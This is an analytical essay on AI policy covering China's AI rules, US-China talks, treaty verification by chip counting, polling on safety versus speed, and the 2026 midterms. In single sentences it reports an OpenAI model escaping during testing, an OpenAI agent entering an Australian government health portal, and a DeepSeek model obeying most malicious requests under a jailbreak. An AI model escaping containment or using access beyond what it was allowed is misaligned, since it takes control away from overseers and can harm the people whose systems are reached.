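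China's main rules on chatbots, the interim measures on generative AI, took effect in August 2023. Companies must train their models on lawfully obtained data, and the output must uphold "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the regulator. Formally, this is a filing and not a license, but officials test the models themselves and can delay a launch. China has therefore had a form of pre-release approval since 2023, three years before David Sacks warned that an "FDA for AI" could cost America the race. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

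Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both a visible notice and hidden data that other platforms can detect. In December 2025 the regulator proposed rules that would require companion chatbots to remind users to take a break after two hours and to bring in a human if a user threatened suicide. An early response to agents came in February 2026, when the industry ministry warned about weak security in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent.

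In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft would restrict companies that deploy certain models overseas, but foreigners could still use those models through a website or an app. It exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies until the final list takes effect.

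| Measure | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm rules | In force since March 2022 | File recommendation algorithms with the regulator |
| Generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the public |
| Labelling rules | In force since September 2025 | Mark AI-generated content |
| Companion chatbot rules | Proposed December 2025 | Protect users from dependence and self-harm |
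| AI export controls | Proposed October 2026 | Get permission to export listed technologies |

### Strict about politics, loose about catastrophe

A technical standard from 2024 shows what officials look for when they assess a chatbot. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Eight of the risks concern political and other banned content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include breaches of privacy and of business ethics. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and answer at least 95% of a set of acceptable ones, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

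None of the 31 risks is about weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, though an October 2023 draft of the standard advised companies to watch for AI that deceives people or copies itself. In September 2025 Chinese authorities published a longer framework on AI safety that discusses loss of control and the use of AI to help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but the framework has no legal force. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

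The 2023 measures also exempt research and development. A lab can train a model of any size without telling the regulator, as long as it doesn't offer the model to the Chinese public. If a Chinese model escaped during testing, as OpenAI's did, running the test would not have broken the main law on generative AI.

Enforcement follows the same priorities. In a campaign that began in April 2025, the regulator took action against more than 3,500 AI products and removed 960,000 pieces of content. DeepSeek's chatbot won't discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Yet when CAISI, the American government's testing center, tried a common jailbreak on one of DeepSeek's models in 2025, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The American government wants people to buy American AI, but anyone can download DeepSeek's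 model and repeat the test.

So Trump's claim is false about AI in general. It is partly true if he meant controls on catastrophic risk, where California and the European Union now require more of developers than any Chinese rule described here. But this supports the disarmament argument less than it seems to, because an American developer that publishes a safety plan is competing with Chinese companies that must spend time and money on censorship, which American companies don't have to do.

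Chinese officials worry about burdening their companies. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures required all output to be accurate and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The final version asks companies to take steps to improve accuracy and drops those fines, although officials can still suspend a service. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a comprehensive AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. The Chinese government has shown that it will slow companies down to keep political control, but not yet that it will do so to prevent a catastrophe.

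### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, denies that the race most Americans have in mind exists. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an essay for The Wire China, he argues that American companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), while China's strategy puts long-term development first. AGI means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. In an academic paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

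Ó hÉigeartaigh is arguing against what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the "dominance doctrine". In this view, AI learns to do AI research, so the leader's progress speeds up and its lead can only grow. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons that could easily disarm everyone else, even countries with nuclear weapons. This view also assumes that the leader can keep control of its AI. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that a lead could one day become permanent. But he doubts that China's government is acting on that belief.

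Official Chinese plans offer some support for his view. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely the country uses AI, such as 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027, but none for building the world's most capable model. In the United States, by contrast, a congressional commission on China recommended in 2024 that the government fund a Manhattan Project-style program to reach AGI. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and that a US government intent on racing would hardly have let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

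American companies promoted the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a campaign in newspaper ads, industry white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay against AI safety regulation, which called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". The article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with the article's author and Transformer's editor, so it is not independent support for his argument. The race could also be real even if American companies had selfish reasons to promote it.

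People who think China is racing point to a 2017 government plan that called AI a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. They also cite two state funds, one of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) set up in 2024 for the chip industry and one of 60 billion yuan set up in 2025 for AI. The October 2026 export controls also support their view, because these are the kind of technology controls that Rendall and colleagues thought were missing.

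Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than their government. The founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot both want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made superintelligence his company's goal and promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years. But the American companies Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested over $300 billion in 2025 alone.

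A shortage of chips could explain that gap just as well as a lack of interest could. David Feith testified to the Senate in June 2026 that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had described limited access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their ambitions. A government that wanted to race but lacked chips might do much of what China is doing: develop its own chips, encourage businesses to use the models it has, and wait. China's present behavior is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it had as many chips as the United States.

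Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200 chips, the best they could buy with a license. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The low orders count against a sprint, because a government that expected the next two years to decide who ruled the world would probably take every chip it could get and worry about self-reliance later. Chinese companies seem to be in more of a hurry, since they rent Nvidia chips in other countries whenever they can.

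Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore has the stronger argument about what China's leaders have been doing, but his conclusion might not stay true. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start to race if enough Americans insist that it already is. A country can also be dangerous to a rival without seeking superintelligence. Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, one skeptic of the race still expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American labs succeed. The skeptic sees no finish line, because a short lead would not give America a monopoly any more than it did with the atomic bomb.

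The first premise of the disarmament argument, that the rival will not restrain itself, does not depend on which side of this dispute is right. If America paused, China could keep improving its models for ordinary commercial reasons and would still catch up.

### Beijing's reply to Amodei

When Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slower AI development and tighter chip controls on China, the Chinese government responded to the chip controls. The commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering".

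American opponents of regulation had used the same word against Anthropic a year earlier, when Sacks accused the company of exaggerating the danger of AI. The foreign ministry was instead accusing Amodei of exaggerating the danger of China. A person could consistently believe one charge and reject the other, and Xi Jinping himself talks about AI as a technology that could escape control.

The state-run newspaper Global Times found three experts to criticize the essay. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, complained that Amodei admits he will need China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which is a Chinese version of the regulatory capture charge. Stan also describes a subtler argument by Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen. Liu said that once people describe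 AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Any foreign government then has reason to treat the company's proposals as moves by the American state, as the commerce ministry did with a blog post.

All three complained that Amodei wanted China to join a slowdown that would leave it further behind. None objected to pacing itself, and a Chinese official could make the same complaint whether or not he feared AI.

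In November 2025 Chinese President Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, which would set international rules and make AI a "public good", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Hosting it would give China more influence over those rules, and the proposal contains little about limits on China's own labs. The United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

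### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Eleven days after Amodei's essay appeared, Xi arrived in Washington for three days of talks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, although their officials had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024.

According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House also said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a name Trump prefers because "artificial" sounds fake to him. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according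 to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "artificial intelligence".

The leaders described the purpose of the talks differently. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). Trump said that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also put its lead at a year or more, in remarks quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most careful estimates put it at four to nine months. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks this confidence made Trump more willing to let the talks go ahead. If he is right, believing in a large lead can make a president more open to diplomacy as well as less interested in restraint.

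On September 8 Bessent said that America could not pause because China wouldn't. By November 10 he was preparing for the next meeting and expected the two sides to share methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These positions are compatible, because sharing test methods doesn't slow either side down. But Bessent, one of the main proponents of the China argument, evidently doesn't think rivalry rules out all cooperation on safety.

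Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent reported that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower promise two years earlier, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

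Trump then announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", because superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when negotiations would start. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he also said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Yet in Shenzhen he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation", and a few days before the meeting his government had tightened the chip controls again. The Chinese account of the talks promised more cooperation on AI but gave no details, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

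The two men plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trump may now find it harder to keep a promise, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, who thinks Trump has less room to act than before.

So far, neither country has accepted any limit on the AI it may build. The most concrete result is the incident channel. One of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health portal in 2026. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese hospital or power company, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack, and someone could use the channel to quickly convince them otherwise. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks what would count as an incident and who would answer on each side.

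In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says the two governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, because a government can't pass on a warning it never received. California already requires some reports, but they go to the state government. A federal reporting rule would therefore be a condition for cooperating with China, which is a problem for anyone who opposes such a rule because of China.

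### Could either side catch the other cheating?

A deal to slow AI down would require much more trust than a hotline would. Skeptics think such a deal is impossible because cheating would be too easy. Rendall and colleagues concede that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and a company could keep a forbidden model on a few hard drives.

People who think a deal is possible would count chips instead of models. Nvidia's H100, a typical recent AI chip, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that. California's and New York's laws begin to apply at 10²⁶ operations. To complete that many in 100 days, a company would need about 29,000 H100s. The chips and their cooling would draw around 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellites and electricity records could reveal a site that large, and inspectors could then ask what the chips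 were doing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 proposal for a halt, sets much lower limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. By the same arithmetic, a cheater with 16 chips would need about five years to reach the training limit. A government could try to secretly link hundreds of small clusters over the internet, but each added site would give inspectors another chance to find one.

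Counting chips has two serious problems. First, governments would have to find the chips that already exist, including those smuggled into China. The US government doesn't know where all of those are, despite trying for years to stop the smuggling. Second, better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. If that number fell by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 120 after five years. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Monitoring could therefore work for several years, but not forever unless the limits kept falling or governments also restricted research.

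Inspectors only need to catch a big violation before it matters. If they had a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project, they would have a 74% chance of finding it within six months and a 93% chance within a year. If the treaty held both countries to half speed, a country that secretly went at full speed would gain half a month of progress every month, or three months in half a year. An American lead of four to nine months would survive that, but it could shrink to one month.

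China would be worse off if the United States cheated than the United States would be if China did, because China starts from behind. A secret American project could widen a seven-month gap to ten. The weaker side therefore has at least as much reason to insist on inspections, although Americans debating verification usually imagine China cheating. The weaker side might also have more to hide. The Soviet Union refused intrusive inspections for decades, partly because secrecy concealed its weaknesses, before accepting them in the 1987 missile treaty.

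Chinese scientists have supported some limits on AI. In 2024 Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and several colleagues joined Western researchers in a statement from Beijing that proposed "red lines" for AI. One would rule out systems that substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. Scientists don't decide Chinese policy, but similar cooperation between physicists on both sides of the Cold War helped make test bans possible.

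### Is a deal needed, and is it wise?

Some advocates of a slowdown, such as Chris Hyams, think China would slow down too, even without a deal, because its labs depend so much on American models. Nobody has tested that estimate, so it would be risky for the American government to rely on it. Recent American measures against distillation and rented chips also give Chinese developers more reason to learn to do without American models and chips.

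Others think arms control for AI would be a mistake even if it worked. Trump gave the simplest reason when he said of slowing down, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot." In his view, any limit hurts the leader more because the leader has more to gain from continuing. Bessent adds that American labs have to stay at the frontier to defend the country against attacks that use Chinese models. He told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from those models, a claim OpenAI's agents had disproved in July.

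These critics have a good example in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States accepted limits on battleships even though it could have outbuilt every other country. The United States then built fewer warships than the naval treaties of the period allowed, while Japan built nearly up to its limits and left the treaty system in 1936. Defenders of the treaty reply that it prevented an expensive race with Britain for more than a decade, and that Congress chose to build so little, which the treaty did not require.

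Trump's objection applies to a treaty that lets China catch up. A treaty that froze the gap would face Salib's objection that China won't agree to stay second. A broad deal would require both governments to fear an accident more than they fear each other, and neither has said that it does. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Narrower agreements, such as Kumari's proposed ban on AI help with biological weapons, avoid most of this difficulty. That ban would make each country safer from terrorists who use the other's models. The United States could also adopt such a rule alone without losing much of its lead, though anyone who wanted to get around it could still use Chinese open-weight models.

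## Do the two framings persuade the public?

Most Americans say they worry about AI and want the government to regulate it, even if that slows its development, so neither framing seems to have persuaded a majority. But most of the worry is about more immediate harms than extinction, and pollsters seldom ask how much of America's lead over China people would give up for a safety rule.

### Is the public panicking?

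Opponents of regulation often say that doomers, with help from journalists, have frightened everyone else. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation of technology, made a version of this argument ten years before the current AI debate. His *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013) defines a "technopanic" as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology, especially one that young people use. The main element is "threat inflation", or describing a danger as bigger or more urgent than a disinterested analysis would justify. He argues that activists, researchers, reporters and politicians all gain from bad news and repeat each other's claims until everybody believes them. The usual result, in his view, is a law that prevents useful inventions to stop a harm that was never likely.

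His examples include a July 1995 Time cover story on "cyberporn" that relied on a study by Martin Rimm, who claimed that 83.5% of online images were pornographic. Other researchers discredited the study within weeks, but members of Congress had already quoted it, and Congress soon passed a law against indecent material online. In 2006, 410 members of the House voted to keep social networks out of schools and libraries because predators might use them to find children, although a government study had found that only 115 of an estimated 150,200 child abductions fit the stereotype of a stranger carrying a child off. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, privacy advocates wanted to ban it from scanning emails to choose advertisements, but eight years later about 425 million people were using it.

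Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, apply the argument to AI. They date the turning point to February 2023, when a New York Times columnist described how Microsoft's chatbot had tried to break up his marriage. The open letters about a pause and about extinction soon followed. An editor at The Guardian said that a piece on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best cases. When researchers interviewed early signers of the pause letter, most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of it warned about. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues accept that AI can do real harm and that many critics discuss it levelheadedly, but they object to rhetoric that pushes legislators toward extreme measures, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that governments be willing to bomb a rogue data center.

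Thierer picked cases in which he thought the fear was unfounded, so they can't show how often such fears are unfounded. One of them is also less convincing now. He criticized talk of a "digital Pearl Harbor" and told the story of an Illinois water pump that Russian hackers had supposedly broken in 2011, but a contractor had logged in while traveling in Russia, and the pump had failed for an unrelated reason. Four years later, however, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and by 2026 an AI model had found serious flaws in every major operating system. People who had dismissed all warnings about cyberattacks because of the Illinois story would have been badly prepared.

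People worry more about ordinary harms from AI than about the dangers in the most alarming stories, which suggests that alarming coverage is not the main cause of public fear. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of Americans said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and forming meaningful relationships. Someone could develop these worries from everyday experience, such as watching a teenager do homework. About half of each party said they were more concerned than excited about AI, so the fear wasn't limited to the side that distrusts technology billionaires.

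In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then stayed near 50% through 2025. The open letters and the first chatbots that millions of people tried both appeared during those first eight months, so the timing of the increase fits more than one explanation.

Later public opinion is harder to explain as a panic. Thierer expects fear to fade as people get used to a technology, as it did with Gmail. By early 2026, 62% of Americans told Pew that they interacted with AI at least several times a week, according to the Los Angeles Times, and 58% worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating it. In November, two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. The exit poll asked a different question from Pew's, so it can't show that concern had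 risen, but concern clearly had not gone away. NDTV Profit links the year's growing unease to data centers and a series of AI-enabled hacks, which are existing developments rather than predictions. People can keep using a product and still want it regulated, just as many drivers want speed limits, although a defender of Thierer could answer that they can't be very afraid of it.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. People who knew more about AI supported regulation more strongly, so ignorance doesn't explain the demand for rules either. Left-right ideology made no significant difference to support.

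Thierer cites a psychological finding that works against his own side, the "third-person effect", in which people think the media influences others more than it influences them. He uses it to explain why censors want to protect everyone except themselves. It could equally explain why people who have read the same headlines about AI as everyone else believe that only others have been misled by them.

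### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some people who dislike talk of doom want more regulation. They complain that such talk distracts from harm that AI is already doing. In 2023 the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Germany and Switzerland that investigates automated systems, makes a more detailed case. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, mainly criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If a trillion people might live in the future, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million counts as saving a million lives, which outweighs any campaign against biased hiring software.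 Loi and colleagues accept that work on present and future risks could support each other, but not while priorities rest on this arithmetic. They add that companies find distant risks convenient, since a disaster that may never come costs them nothing today. As evidence of influence, they mention the $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research and a fellow whom an Open Philanthropy program placed with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy.

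This is a fair criticism of longtermists, but many people who fear extinction don't base their case on a trillion future lives. Evan Hubinger puts the odds of extinction above 10% within a decade, which implies more than 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. The point about convenience was also stronger in 2025 than it is now, because some advocates have since asked for limits on development and a power to block releases, which could cost companies a great deal. A fellow in a senator's office had access to the senator, but that doesn't mean the senator neglected other issues.

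The claim about the public is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Each participant read five items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or nothing. Everyone then answered questions about various outcomes, including whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years and how much they would matter.

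Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. So alarming coverage has some effect, as Thierer would expect, but the effect is small. Reading about catastrophe did not reliably make people care less about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it raised their rating of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. The increase was 0.12 points in the third experiment and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

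The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, designed partly to check such results, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance.

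Regardless of what they had read, participants in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes. They also rated the impact of both about the same, which is surprising if the catastrophes include human extinction. They may have imagined milder catastrophes, or a scale that stops at ten may have left too little room to rate extinction above other serious harms.

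These experiments can show how readers respond a few minutes after seeing five headlines, but not how years of such headlines affect institutions. A person can rate two dangers as serious, but a Senate committee has limited time for hearings and a foundation has limited money, so each has to choose what to prioritize.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument about these wider effects step by step. In this version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. Together, these effects are supposed to draw attention away from present harms.

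Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for any of the four. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in a year, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. Technology executives have long influenced policy in other fields, and industries such as tobacco have usually used their influence to play down risks. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also cite steady or growing public interest in AI ethics. They concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

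Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, so he is not a neutral judge of whether such letters do harm. His argument also has a gap: even if interest in present harms grew, it might have grown faster without the talk of extinction, and nobody can observe what would have happened.

Legislative records are more useful for judging whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns about AI. American states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, and only California and New York passed laws on frontier models, which suggests little crowding out in state legislatures. The effect on funding is harder to judge, because it depends on what donors would have done otherwise. Open Philanthropy also gives heavily to global health, so money it didn't give to AI safety might well have bought mosquito nets rather than an audit of hiring software.

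### Speed or safety?

When pollsters ask Americans to choose between safety and speed, safety wins easily, but the margin depends on the question.

In spring 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. People chose the rules by 80% to 9%. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. That group had no obvious reason to want this answer. But the question paired AI safety with data security, which nearly everyone likes, and did not mention China.

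A June 2024 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favors strict rules, asked people to choose between moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI and taking a "careful controlled approach." Among both Democrats and Republicans, 75% preferred the careful approach. However, the question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone whose main concern was China could have chosen it too. The poll shows that a security argument for caution can compete with a security argument for speed, but not that people would accept a smaller lead.

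Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose safety-first proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation-first proposals roughly 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. That gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. It was still far smaller than Gallup's, partly because even the innovation-first proposals were forms of regulation, and partly because a person might choose one for another feature, such as government control.

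| Survey | Who was behind it | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American competitiveness | Keep safety rules even if AI is slower, or go as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for the rules |
| YouGov, 2024 | AI Policy Institute, which favors strict rules | A careful approach, or being first to extremely powerful AI | 75% of each party for the careful approach |
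| Lundgren and Tallberg, 2025 | Political scientists at two Swedish universities | Proposals that put safety first, or innovation first | About 56% to 44% for safety, in seven countries |

The preference for safety was just as strong when the proposals concerned AI in warfare, where the China argument should have the most force. The United States had one of the strongest preferences. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but too weakly for the result to be statistically significant. Neither Americans nor Chinese preferred international rules to national ones, a result that skeptics of treaties could fairly cite.

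Highly educated, high-income respondents in professional or managerial jobs favored safety less strongly than other respondents. Officials and their advisers mostly come from this group, which may help explain why the China argument has more support in Washington than in polls.

None of these surveys shows whether hearing about the race changes anyone's mind, but an older experiment tested this. In June 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at a research center at Oxford, told 2,000 Americans that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. They gave some of them an argument for staying ahead, others a warning that the race could lead to war, and others an appeal to common humanity. The messages did little to change what people wanted. Many supported both investing more in military AI and cooperating with China, even though the questions presented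 a trade-off between them. The experiment ran more than four years before ChatGPT, when most people had little reason to have an opinion, and the China argument may be more persuasive now that Chinese models are good.

A better question would specify how much of a lead a rule would use up. Many of the 80% might support a rule that used up one month of a seven-month lead and oppose one that used up all of it. Most people also rarely discuss the subject of these surveys, so a well-funded campaign could probably still change some of the answers.

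### The 2026 midterms

Elections are a tougher test than surveys, because voters have to weigh AI against everything else they care about. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and people on both sides of the AI debate looked for a verdict in the results, though the campaigns had not made one easy to find.

The industry-backed group Leading the Future talks to reporters about beating China, but its advertisements avoided the subject. The Los Angeles Times reported in February that the group was copying a strategy that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry, with ads about the economy and immigration that might not mention AI. Public First, which wants stricter rules, didn't lead with the risk of extinction either. It said it represented voters worried about AI's effects on "kids, workers, consumers, and the American economy". These choices suggest that neither group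 thought its most dramatic argument would win many votes.

Leading the Future, the industry group, backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them (85%) won, by an early count that left two races undecided. Public First, the safety group, backed 17, of whom ten (59%) won. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. A group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who had an even chance would expect 42 wins even if it changed no votes.

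Leading the Future did badly in races where the outcome was in doubt. Its network and a related group spent over $4 million on Republican Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump carried by 18 points in 2024. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* lists two more Republicans, in North Carolina and Montana, who lost House races after the group spent over $500,000 on each. Some of the winners it backed may also disappoint it. Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, supported state AI rules after the group spent more than $2 million on him.

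Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law. But UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the group had more success with Democratic candidates than with Republican ones. Since it backed both for their views on AI, the difference suggests party mattered more to voters than AI policy.

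Party does not affect the comparison in a primary, and the most expensive one went the other way. In June Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan, although Public First had spent almost twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. Even that result is hard to interpret. According to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, each group shared its own poll during the campaign, and only Public First's had Bores ahead.

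*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, as saying that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". She had no reason to favor the Democrats. But her party lost almost everywhere, which would make any of its messages look ineffective, and the Democrats who campaigned on AI mostly talked about data centers. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both used voters' unease about them to defeat Republicans. Forty-three cities also voted to restrict data centers. Those votes measure public opinion more directly than a race between two candidates does, but they reflect opinion about buildings, electricity and water more than opinion about AI safety.

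Exit polls don't settle how much AI mattered to voters. In one, 56% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Yet *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Both can be true, since people readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, and the exit poll asked about AI and data centers in the same question.

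The groups' behavior is better evidence of the public mood. HR NEWS cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest AI networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, after spending $50.7 million on primaries. They pulled back once it was clear how voters felt about data centers and AI. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money.

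However, opponents of regulation may not need to persuade the public. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents can therefore block a bill with 41 senators.
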